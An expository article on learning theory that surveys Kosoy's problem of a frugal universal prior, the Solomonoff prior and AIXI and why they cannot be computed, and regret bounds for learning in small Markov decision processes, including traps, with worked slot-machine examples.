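# Priors that are both rich and efficiently learnable, from the Solomonoff prior to small Markov decision processes

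## What a prior for a general learner has to do

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the possible ways the world might work before it has observed anything. Every learner needs a prior or some equivalent restriction, because past data are compatible with any continuation, and a method that favours no pattern over another can only guess. The choice of prior determines what the learner can learn and how efficiently. Theorists understand two kinds of prior well: those that cover nearly every conceivable world but that no machine can use, and those that suit real machines but cover only very small worlds. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion who works on the theory of goal-directed agents, has posed the problem of finding a *frugal universal prior*, her term for a prior between these two kinds.

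### The agent and its hypotheses

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect a large total reward over time. The history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any history and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history.

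These definitions are very general. In Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent has to keep the whole history, because no shorter summary is sufficient in every environment. Perhaps for that reason, research on provably efficient learning has seldom focused on such environments, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes. The usual simplification is the Markov decision process (MDP), an environment whose next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent can see the state, then what comes next depends only on the latest observation and action, as *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) explains.

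The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible, and a prior over that class. After each observation, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

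A slot machine with two arms can show all of this. Theorists call such a machine a "bandit", and it is equivalent to an MDP with a single state. One arm pays a coin with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The agent knows these rates but not which arm has which. Its class has two members: L, under which the left arm is better, and R, under which the right arm is better. The prior gives each of them 1/2. Four pulls might go as follows.

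| Pull | Result | Probability under L | Probability under R | Odds, L to R | Posterior of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1. Left | pays | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 2. Left | pays nothing | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3. Right | pays nothing | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 4. Left | pays | 3/4 | 1/4 | 9 : 1 | 90% |

Each pull multiplies or divides the odds by three, whichever arm the agent chooses. Both arms are therefore equally informative, so the agent loses no information by always pulling the arm that currently looks better. If the two known rates sum to 1, this greedy policy is Bayes-optimal under any prior, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a historical survey, traces the proof to 1956.

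A learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Here the best policy pulls the better arm every time, and each pull of the worse arm loses half a coin on average. Bayesian regret is the average regret over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The first pull is a blind choice and adds 1/4 of a coin to the Bayesian regret. The second is made with 75% confidence and adds 1/8. The losses shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In an endless game, the greedy agent pulls the worse arm twice on average, for a total regret of one coin, whereas an agent that chose at random would lose an average of a quarter of a coin on every pull.

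A hypothesis class is learnable if some learning method drives the average regret per step towards zero in every environment of the class as the agent's time horizon grows. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the prior. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an exposition of the theory, if the class is countable and the prior gives every hypothesis positive probability, Bayesian regret per step vanishes in the limit exactly when regret per step vanishes under each hypothesis, so the average does not conceal a failure under any of them.

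Some classes fail the test whatever method the agent uses. If the first pull permanently locks the other arm, the agent is stuck with the worse arm half the time, and its Bayesian regret grows by a quarter of a coin per pull forever. An action whose harm the agent can never undo is called a trap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives another example with two environments. In the first, one action leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and the second environment swaps these outcomes, so no learner can have low regret in both.

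### Data, learning time and planning time

A learner has three separate requirements, which are easy to miss in the slot machine example because all three are small. It needs data, measured as the steps of experience it takes before it behaves well. It needs computation to turn those data into beliefs or some other guide to action. It also needs computation to plan, which means working out a good policy once the environment is known. A prior may require little of one of these and far too much of another.

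In sequence prediction, a learner only guesses the next symbol, and its guesses have no effect on the world. This involves no planning, so the data the learner needs can be cleanly separated from the computation it needs. Fewer than 2^101 rules for producing a string of zeros and ones can be described in at most 100 bits. Suppose the predictor always gives the answer on which most of the remaining rules agree, and discards the rules that turn out wrong. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so if one of the rules is correct, the predictor makes at most about 100 mistakes. It needs very little data, but at the first step it has to consult some 10^30 rules.

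Kosoy (2026) formalizes this contrast with two definitions in *Stringological sequence prediction I*. Both use a complexity measure, a function that assigns a number to every string. A predictor is statistically efficient if the number of mistakes it makes is at most proportional to the string's complexity, up to logarithmic factors. It is computationally efficient if its memory is at most polynomial in the complexity and the logarithm of the string's length, and each step takes time polynomial in the size of that memory. She also proves that a statistically efficient predictor exists if and only if the number of strings with complexity at most *m* is no more than about 2^*m*, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This criterion does not determine whether any fast algorithm can achieve statistical efficiency.

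Planning can take a lot of computation even when the agent has nothing left to learn. A chess player who knows the rules still has to find a good move. Kosoy cites a formal version of this for partially observed MDPs, in which the agent gets only incomplete information about the current state. A computer can simulate such a process in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, which is the usual formal criterion for feasibility. But finding a near-optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for PSPACE-hard problems.

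Planning under uncertainty adds a further burden, because the agent has to weigh how much it will learn from each action. *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) notes that the greedy policy is not optimal for two-armed bandits in general. A small change to the slot machine makes this policy fail. Suppose the right arm always pays 0.52 coins, while the left arm pays one coin with a fixed probability that is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4. The left arm's expected payoff on the first pull is 0.50, so a greedy agent never tries it and collects 1.04 coins in two pulls. An agent that tries the left arm first, and switches to the right arm if it loses, expects about 1.07.

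With two pulls, this calculation is easy. With long horizons and many hypotheses, the tree of possible histories grows exponentially, and the Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable to find, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out. Low regret is a more modest aim. Kosoy observes that for some priors, a feasible algorithm approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour without tracking each hypothesis or computing the exact posterior. A prior should therefore allow some fast algorithm to do nearly as well as exact Bayesian reasoning in the long run.

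### Kosoy's four requirements

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists four properties that the prior, or more precisely a family of priors, should have.

1. It favours simplicity: hypotheses with shorter descriptions receive higher probability.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an approximately optimal policy is feasible to find. Her suggested meaning of "feasible" is time polynomial in the length of the history and in the description length of the hypothesis, which is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language.
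4. Traps aside, a feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound. Here she suggests time polynomial in the length of the history.

The first property is a formal version of Occam's razor, and the slot machine shows how much extra data it can require. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability, and R takes three more bits to describe than L. The agent then starts with odds of 8 to 1 for L. Every pull still changes the odds by a factor of three, so the agent will favour R once it has seen two more results in favour of R than of L. If R took 100 more bits to describe, that difference would have to be 64. When every step is informative, the data a learner needs grow only in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis's description, so the learner can consider an enormous class of hypotheses as long as the true one has a reasonably short description.

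Richness makes the third property difficult. For an MDP with no special structure, planning time and data both grow with the number of states. A world of *n* objects with *m* possible conditions each has *m* to the power *n* states, so twenty objects with ten conditions each give 10^20. The description of such a world may still be short if it treats the objects one at a time. Kosoy asks for time polynomial in description length, which rules out any method that goes through the states one by one, so a planner has to exploit whatever structure made the description short.

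For the fourth property she begins from a bound that seems natural. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that describes the environment (its Kolmogorov complexity), τ its diameter, and *T* the number of steps. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the best policy for that journey; it enters because a state that takes ever longer to leave becomes a trap in the limit. The hoped-for regret, as Kosoy writes it, is of order

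K^α · τ^β · T^δ,

up to logarithmic factors, for constants α, β and δ with δ below 1. The last condition is the one that amounts to learning. With δ = 1/2, a hundredfold longer life brings only ten times the regret, and the loss per step falls to a tenth. Kosoy herself shows that environments with a hidden password defeat a bound of exactly this form, so the fourth requirement has to mean something close to it, and part of the problem is to find out what.

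She thinks the fourth property is probably strictly stronger than the third. The fourth implies the third, because a fast learner with low regret under every hypothesis is also, over a long enough life, a fast and nearly optimal policy for each of them. The converse may fail, because an agent might plan well in any environment it was told about and still have no quick way to discover which one it is in.

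The exemption for traps is a large one, since many real-world actions are irreversible. Kosoy makes it because no regret bound is possible in general when there are traps, and because even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy then becomes NP-hard. According to Kosoy, the approximation is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. No polynomial-time method can do it if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists expect. A prior with all four properties would therefore still leave an agent without guidance when an action could do irreversible harm.

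The need to plan also limits how rich the prior can be. If the agent has to plan well under each hypothesis, then each hypothesis usually has to be feasible to simulate. The actual world contains other agents and far more detail than any one agent can compute, so it will almost certainly not be among the hypotheses. Learning theorists call such a problem nonrealizable. This is why the second requirement is stated in terms of models applicable to the world. Guarantees proved for a true environment inside the hypothesis class do not automatically hold when the true environment is outside it.

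### The gap

Existing theory meets these requirements only in part. Feasible algorithms with regret bounds exist for narrow classes of environments, such as MDPs with few states. Kosoy finds that priors of this type usually contain no form of Occam's razor, exclude traps, and cannot express a sophisticated model of anything real. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable world but is uncomputable. Even if the prior is limited to short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, standard assumptions about which computations are hard rule out a feasible learner.

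The same difficulty arises in the simpler problem of prediction. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) lists three requirements for a predictor: efficient computation, strong provable bounds on its mistakes, and nearly perfect prediction in the long run for rich natural classes of deterministic sequences. Kosoy writes that earlier work satisfies any two of these, but that there are few examples of all three.

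Kosoy conjectures that between the poor classes and the impossible ones lies a class small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful. Her main reason is empirical, since she thinks the existence of such a class is the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning. Classes of intermediate size certainly exist, but every class rich enough to describe the real world might already contain problems too hard to learn or to plan for. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called the problem "still very much open". Her 2026 results meet all three demands on a predictor for certain classes of highly structured sequences. In the post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she described deterministic prediction as a toy setting and saw no barrier in principle to extending the work to random processes and to agents that act.

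## The Solomonoff prior and why it cannot be computed

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving shorter programs more weight. The resulting prior favours simplicity and covers every computable world, so it has the first two of Kosoy's properties. A learner using it would also need very little data. But no machine can compute the prior, and its guarantees weaken once the learner has to act as well as predict.

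### A sum over programs

Start with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program written in its own code. This one reads its program one bit at a time and writes zeros and ones that it can never erase. Now let coin flips supply the program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. The flips spell out a given program p, of length |p|, with probability 2^(−|p|), so

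M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. It leaves out any program that only adds further bits to one already counted.

Suppose x is a string of a thousand zeros. Fair coin flips would produce it with probability 2^(−1000). If some 50-bit program prints zeros forever, M(x) is at least 2^(−50). The predicted probability that a one comes next is M(x1)/M(x), which is the share of the weight on programs whose output begins with x that belongs to those that continue with a one. A program that switches to a one at exactly that point normally has to contain the number 1,000 or some way of computing it. That makes it longer than the program that prints only zeros, so it gets less weight.

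Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture. Each hypothesis μ assigns a probability μ(x) to every string x and has prior weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of its shortest description. Some hypotheses have probabilities that add up to less than 1, because a program may stop after writing finitely many symbols. Such a hypothesis is called a semimeasure.

### Dominance and the error bound

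Suppose the data come from a source μ, and a program of K bits turns coin flips into samples from that source. With probability 2^(−K) the first K flips spell out this program, and the remaining flips then produce x with probability μ(x). Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x)

for every string x, however long. This property is called dominance, and the error bound follows from it in four steps.

1. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K ln 2. The right-hand side does not depend on the length of x.
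2. Average the left-hand side over the strings that μ produces. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from μ, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions.
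4. When there are two possible symbols, the divergence of a single prediction is at least twice the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a one. The squared differences therefore add up to at most half of K ln 2.

Over an infinite sequence, the total expected squared error is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K, or about 0.347 K. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, credit the theorem to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the bound is about 347. A prediction off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average M can be that far off at most about 34,700 times.

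If the source is deterministic, a simpler argument bounds the number of mistakes. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, M gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the whole string. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−K), so the learner makes at most K mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the same bound. A predictor that eliminates wrong rules from a finite list also makes about one mistake per bit of the rule's description, but here the list is infinite.

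When a source is random, even a predictor that knows it makes some errors. If that predictor makes E errors, M makes at most about E plus a multiple of the square root of E, according to Leike and Hutter. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a learner that predicts whole blocks of symbols, and concludes that it succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of its source. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and the sequence has a million blocks, the average divergence is at most a thousandth of a bit per block.

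### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents in 2000. His agent, AIXI, is the Bayes-optimal policy for discounted rewards under a Solomonoff prior over environments, which gives each computable environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

The proof of the error bound applies only to the observations that the agent receives. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but generally not the results of actions it does not take. In the earlier slot machine example, the right arm always pays 0.52 coins and the left arm pays a coin with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. An agent that only ever pulls the right arm soon predicts its payoffs almost perfectly. But if the left arm's probability is 3/4, the agent will forever earn, on average, 0.23 coins less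 per pull than it could.

With a sensible prior and a long horizon, a Bayes-optimal agent would try the left arm. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI never does. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always pull the right arm", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior mixes ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε, for some small ε. It is still universal because it contains ξ and so gives every computable environment a positive weight.

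While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, the agent expects less than 0.01 coins per step from deviating and, after some experience, about 0.52 from following the policy, so it never pulls the left arm. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. The agent gives up the policy only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it.

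According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had hoped that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but bad universal priors show that it need not. AIXI does have the weaker property of Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

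Extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This can bring the agent to good behaviour in the limit, but a guarantee about the limit doesn't bound how long that takes, and an agent that explores may enter a trap.

### Why no machine can compute it

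A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−|p|) to its estimate whenever a program p has written out x. The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x), but the computer cannot determine how close the estimate is. A 3-bit program that has written nothing so far may be stuck in a loop, or it may be about to write x and add 1/8 to the total. Settling such questions in general would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

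Predictions are even harder to approximate. The predicted probability that 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both numbers rise at unknown rates, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall.

A proof by contradiction shows that no program can compute M's predictions. Suppose one could. We could then use it to build a sequence by writing, at every step, a symbol whose probability under M is at most 1/2. After n steps, the sequence's probability under M is at most 2^(−n). But this construction is a program of some fixed length K, so by dominance the probability can never fall below 2^(−K). These two bounds contradict each other once n exceeds K.

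Leike and Hutter (2017) measure how far M and its variants are from being computable using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the number of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses needed to define them in terms of a mechanical check. The halting problem needs only one clause, "there is a step at which the program stops." A function is limit computable if some algorithm produces guesses that converge to the right value, even if it never indicates when a guess is close. Limit computability is an important threshold in the hierarchy because an ordinary computer cannot converge on the values of any function beyond it.

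| Variant | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Approachable from below, not computable | Limit computable, not approachable from one side |
| M, rescaled so that probabilities sum to 1 | Limit computable, not approachable from one side | Limit computable, not approachable from one side |
| M without the programs that stop writing | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
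| M without those programs, rescaled | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

The negative results in the last two rows hold for particular universal machines. These variants are harder because computing them requires establishing that a program never stops writing, a condition with two quantifiers: for every length, there is a time by which the output has reached that length.

AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine. If it were computable, one could program an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn that its own behaviour brings no reward. It would still give some weight to the true environment, where deviating is rewarded, so it would eventually have to act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a fixed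 margin of the best is limit computable. The exact version may have to decide whether two actions have equal value, and Leike and Hutter show only that it is at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

### The choice of machine

M depends on the choice of universal machine, which is like the choice of programming language. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine raises the complexity of a source by at most the length of the translator. A translator of 1,000 bits raises the error bound by about 347, however long the sequence is.

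Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that this constant is fixed only once both machines have been chosen. For any particular string, one can choose a second machine that makes the difference arbitrarily large. For example, a programming language could have a one-bit command for "ten zeros, then ones forever", and a learner using that language would expect a one after ten zeros. The learner recovers given enough data, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the first ten observations. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, similarly concedes that when the history is short, the priors that evolution has given people may be better than Solomonoff's.

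An agent that acts may never recover from a bad choice of universal machine. The dogmatic prior corresponds to a legitimate choice of machine, and the agent never takes the action that would reveal its mistake. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. They also describe a machine that scrambles the agent's first *m* actions, so that an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps regards all policies as equally good. They call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. But excluding unnatural machines requires defining a natural one, and in 2015 they saw no prospect of a definition.

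### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually respond to its incomputability by proposing a computable approximation. Sterkenburg relates that Neth argued in 2023 that they cannot combine this response with their usual defence of the prior's dependence on the choice of universal machine.

That defence relies on convergence. Two Solomonoff priors based on different machines dominate each other, so their predictions converge given enough data from a computable source. Two computable approximations, P and Q, have no such guarantee. The construction from the incomputability proof, applied to P, gives a computable sequence that P never learns but Q may well learn. If it does, Q approaches certainty on this sequence while P predicts no better than a coin flip. The choice between P and Q can therefore matter however much data there is, and the choice of machine behind them may too.

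One response is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. This restores agreement, but it requires an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and the prior was appealing because it made no such assumption. Another response is to insist that M remains the learner's real prior and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. This is hard to defend for a physical machine, because if everything it does comes from a computable process, nothing in its behaviour shows that it holds M rather than P.

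### The no-free-lunch objection

Sterkenburg argues that no prior can be universal, not even the Solomonoff prior. According to the no-free-lunch principle, every learning method relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The Solomonoff prior looks like an exception because it assumes only that the world is computable, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The proof is the construction used above against P, and it works against any computable predictor.

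Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, enlarged the class of hypotheses from computable probability distributions to semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. M belongs to this larger class and dominates everything in it, so Putnam's argument seems not to apply. Sterkenburg replies that a learner needs M's predictions, which cannot be approximated from below. They are limit computable, but if the requirement is relaxed to that level, the same argument rules out universality there, as it does at every higher level of the hierarchy.

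The problem also arises in practice, because a learner with a deadline must decide when to stop refining its estimates. If it uses a computable rule to decide, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence that it fails to predict. Without a computable rule, no machine can carry out the procedure.

Whether nature itself is computable matters less. A predictor's log loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that occurred. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives from dominance that, on every sequence, computable or not, M's log loss exceeds that of any other machine by at most that machine's complexity in bits. For example, a machine that always predicts zero will beat M on a string of zeros, but only by a fixed amount. Finding the regular part of an otherwise incomputable sequence is a separate,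 harder problem.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes anything. M succeeds because it dominates the other hypotheses, and any mixture that gives each hypothesis a positive weight also dominates them. This is correct about success in the limit, but the weights determine how much data the learner needs. The error bound grows with the logarithm of one over the true source's weight, so a source with a tiny weight can take very long to learn. Lang explains that among all weightings that a computer can approach from below, Solomonoff's gives the best bound up to an additive constant.

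### An unreachable ideal as a guide

Solomonoff knew that his prior was incomputable but defended it as a standard of comparison, writing in 1997 that it could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Exhaustive search is a similar ideal in chess, since it solves the game in theory but no computer can carry it out. A designer can approximate the Solomonoff prior by limiting the running time of the programs, and raising the limit improves the approximation. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal is useful only if it is limit computable, since otherwise no machine could approximate it, and M meets this condition. They add that AIXI has already inspired some impressive applications.

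Sterkenburg considers the advice to approximate the ideal nearly empty, because for any computable method, one can design a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Every approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and the theory does not show which approximations do better in the short run. Sterkenburg recommends that designers think instead about which biases their methods have and which they should have.

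Sterkenburg is right that the ideal is weak as design advice. It is more useful as a benchmark, because the bound of 0.347 K applies to a learner with unlimited computation, and a practical prior can be judged by how much more data it needs than that learner. Putnam's argument is also less damaging to a practical prior than to a universal one. Generating the sequence that defeats a computable predictor requires running the predictor at every step, so the source needs at least as much computation as the learner. The argument therefore does not rule out a computable prior that covers every source requiring less computation than the learner.

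## Markov decision processes with few states

A prior over Markov decision processes with few states is nearly the opposite of the Solomonoff prior. Real computers can learn and plan with it, and theorists know quite precisely how much data learning takes. However, it covers only worlds small enough to list state by state.

An MDP with S states and A actions can be written as a table that gives, for each state and action, the average reward (between 0 and 1) and the probability of each next state. The table has S²A independent numbers, or 400 for ten states and four actions. The agent knows S and A and sees which state it is in, but it has to learn the numbers in the table.

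Once the agent knows the table, planning is easy. The standard method, value iteration, finds the largest expected reward from each state over one step, uses the results to find it over two steps, and continues until the best actions stop changing. Each round takes about S²A operations. Most tables have no description much shorter than the table itself, so for them a planning time polynomial in S is also polynomial in description length, which meets Kosoy's third requirement.

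### Learning by optimism

An agent that trusts its current estimates may never try the action that would prove them wrong. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with an optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, which assumes the most favourable possibility wherever the data are inconclusive. It works in episodes, each with four steps.

1. For each action in each state, count the tries so far and compute the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
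2. Form the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with these estimates. After N tries of an action in a state, the margin of error is proportional to 1/√N.
3. Search this set for the MDP whose best policy earns the most, and compute that policy. A modified form of value iteration does both at once.
4. Follow the policy until the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled, then start a new episode.

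The true MDP is very probably in the set. If it is, the reward predicted by the optimistic MDP is at least as high as the best policy can earn, up to a small computing error, so the regret is at most the gap between the predicted reward and the reward actually earned.

This gap comes mainly from errors in the estimated transition probabilities. After N tries of an action in a given state, these errors add up to about √(S/N). Landing in a worse state than predicted loses the agent at most D units of reward, where D is the diameter, because the agent could reach the better state in D steps on average and misses at most one unit of reward per step. The agent therefore loses at most about D√(S/N) per step. Over T steps, with the tries spread over SA state-action pairs, the total loss is about D√S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT).

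With its constants and logarithm, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

UCRL2 also needs only modest computation, because it makes a new plan only at the start of each episode. With ten states and four actions, it plans at most about 860 times in 16 million steps.

### Learning by posterior sampling

Unlike UCRL2, which has a hypothesis class but no prior over it, posterior sampling uses a prior. It is Thompson sampling applied to MDPs, and it was a heuristic without guarantees until Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. In their setting, the agent acts in episodes of known length τ, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one. At the start of each episode, the algorithm updates its posterior,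 draws one MDP from it and computes the best policy for that MDP, which it follows until the episode ends.

The algorithm chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. In the slot machine example, an agent that is 75% confident that the left arm is best would pull it three times out of four. The agent explores less as its posterior narrows.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data, the true MDP and the drawn MDP have the same probability distribution. The best policy for each MDP therefore earns the same reward on average when followed in that MDP. As with UCRL2, the expected regret then reduces to the gap between the reward that the agent's model predicts and the reward the agent gets.

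The resulting bound is τS√(AT), up to logarithms, and it holds for any prior. The episode length τ replaces the diameter because the reset limits the effects of any bad outcome to τ steps. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improves the bound by a factor of √S and reports that posterior sampling dramatically outperforms UCRL2 in simulations. Osband and colleagues suggest that this is because UCRL2 guards against the worst possible error in every state and action simultaneously, which is more caution than the data usually justify.

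These are bounds on Bayesian regret, so they allow poor performance in some MDPs, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. An MDP with a prior probability of 1/1,000 could have a thousand times the average regret without violating the bound. Later algorithms combine sampling with optimism to get worst-case guarantees.

### The cost of more states

Without constants and logarithms, the UCRL2 bound on average regret per step is DS√(A/T), which falls below 0.1 once T exceeds 100 · D²S²A. With ten states, four actions and a diameter of 20, that takes 16 million steps, or about six months at one step per second. With 1,000 states and the rest unchanged, it takes 160 billion steps, or about 5,000 years. With the constants and logarithms included, the bound requires about 560 billion steps at 95% confidence even for the ten-state MDP.

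Jaksch and colleagues prove a limit on how far a better algorithm can reduce these numbers. For every algorithm, there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. By comparison, a bandit with B arms has an unavoidable regret of order √(BT). An MDP has SA state-action pairs to try, and a bad choice can waste D steps instead of one.

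The UCRL2 bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of about √(DS). *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret has the best possible order without any advance knowledge of the MDP. Its regret bound replaces the diameter with the span, which is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward under the best policy. The span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller. The algorithm estimates from the data how much better one state is than another, and uses these estimates to limit its optimism.

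However, their bound has a second term that is larger than the first until T reaches span^10 · S^40 · A^20. For the ten-state MDP with a span of 20, this is about 10^65 steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the threshold to span² · S³ · A, or 1.6 million steps for the same MDP. If the MDP is deterministic, the regret of the paper's algorithm hardly grows with time. The table compares the number of steps needed to guarantee an average regret below 0.1, again without constants and logarithms, for four actions and a span and diameter of 20.

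| Guarantee | 10 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 16 million | 160 billion |
| Zamir and colleagues, span unknown | 1.6 million | 1.6 trillion |
| Zamir and colleagues, span known in advance | about 200,000 | about 900 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 80,000 | 8 million |

With 1,000 states and an unknown span, the newest guarantee takes effect later than the one from 2010, although its long-run rate is better. Knowing the span in advance makes a difference of three orders of magnitude. Even the lower bound is proportional to the number of states, because the class contains every possible table and the agent may learn nothing about one state from its experience in another.

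Kosoy's three objections to such priors concern traps, simplicity and richness.

### Traps

All the bounds for a single uninterrupted life assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy's pair of environments shows why. In the first, button A leads to a state with reward 1 forever and button B to a state with reward 0 forever. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. Over T steps, an agent that presses A with probability p loses (1 − p)T on average in the first environment and pT in the second, so it loses at least T/2 in one of them. More computation would not reduce this loss, because the agent can only find out which button is good by pressing one, and it cannot undo the press.

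Either environment is trivial to learn on its own, but a class that contains both is unlearnable. Now suppose that at each step the bad state has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the agent back to the start. The agent can then correct its mistake, but half the time it first loses about a million steps. The diameter in the UCRL2 bound accounts for this delay, and a trap makes the diameter infinite.

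Learners designed for worlds without traps do badly in worlds with them. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy remarks that posterior sampling is more or less certain to walk into any trap, given enough time. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 per step while it stays on a cliff, but can also jump off. It gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that jumping leads to a reward of 1 forever, and 99% to the hypothesis that it leads to 0 forever. Staying on the cliff gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. In each episode, the agent has a 1% chance of drawing the favourable hypothesis and jumping. After 100 episodes without a reset, the probability that it has jumped is 63%. UCRL2 would jump even sooner, because no data rule out the higher reward.

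The Bayes-optimal policy never jumps, since jumping has an expected reward of 0.01 per step. Bayes-optimality therefore still makes sense when there are traps, even though low regret is impossible, but the optimal policy is hard to compute. Without traps, posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimal performance in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs. Kosoy asked whether any algorithm could do the same with traps, and later added that an answer on a theoretical computer science Q&A site had more or less settled the question. Even if every hypothesis is deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, and the unavoidable error is at least of order 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses. There seems to be no published proof of this exact claim, but a bound of the same form follows from the satisfiability problem.

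That NP-hard problem is to decide whether some setting of n switches meets all of m conditions, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Suppose an agent has m equally likely hypotheses, one for each condition, and sets the switches one by one. Under each hypothesis, the agent enters a state of permanent reward as soon as it meets the corresponding condition, or a state of permanent loss if it sets the last switch without meeting it. Each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with only n + 2 states.

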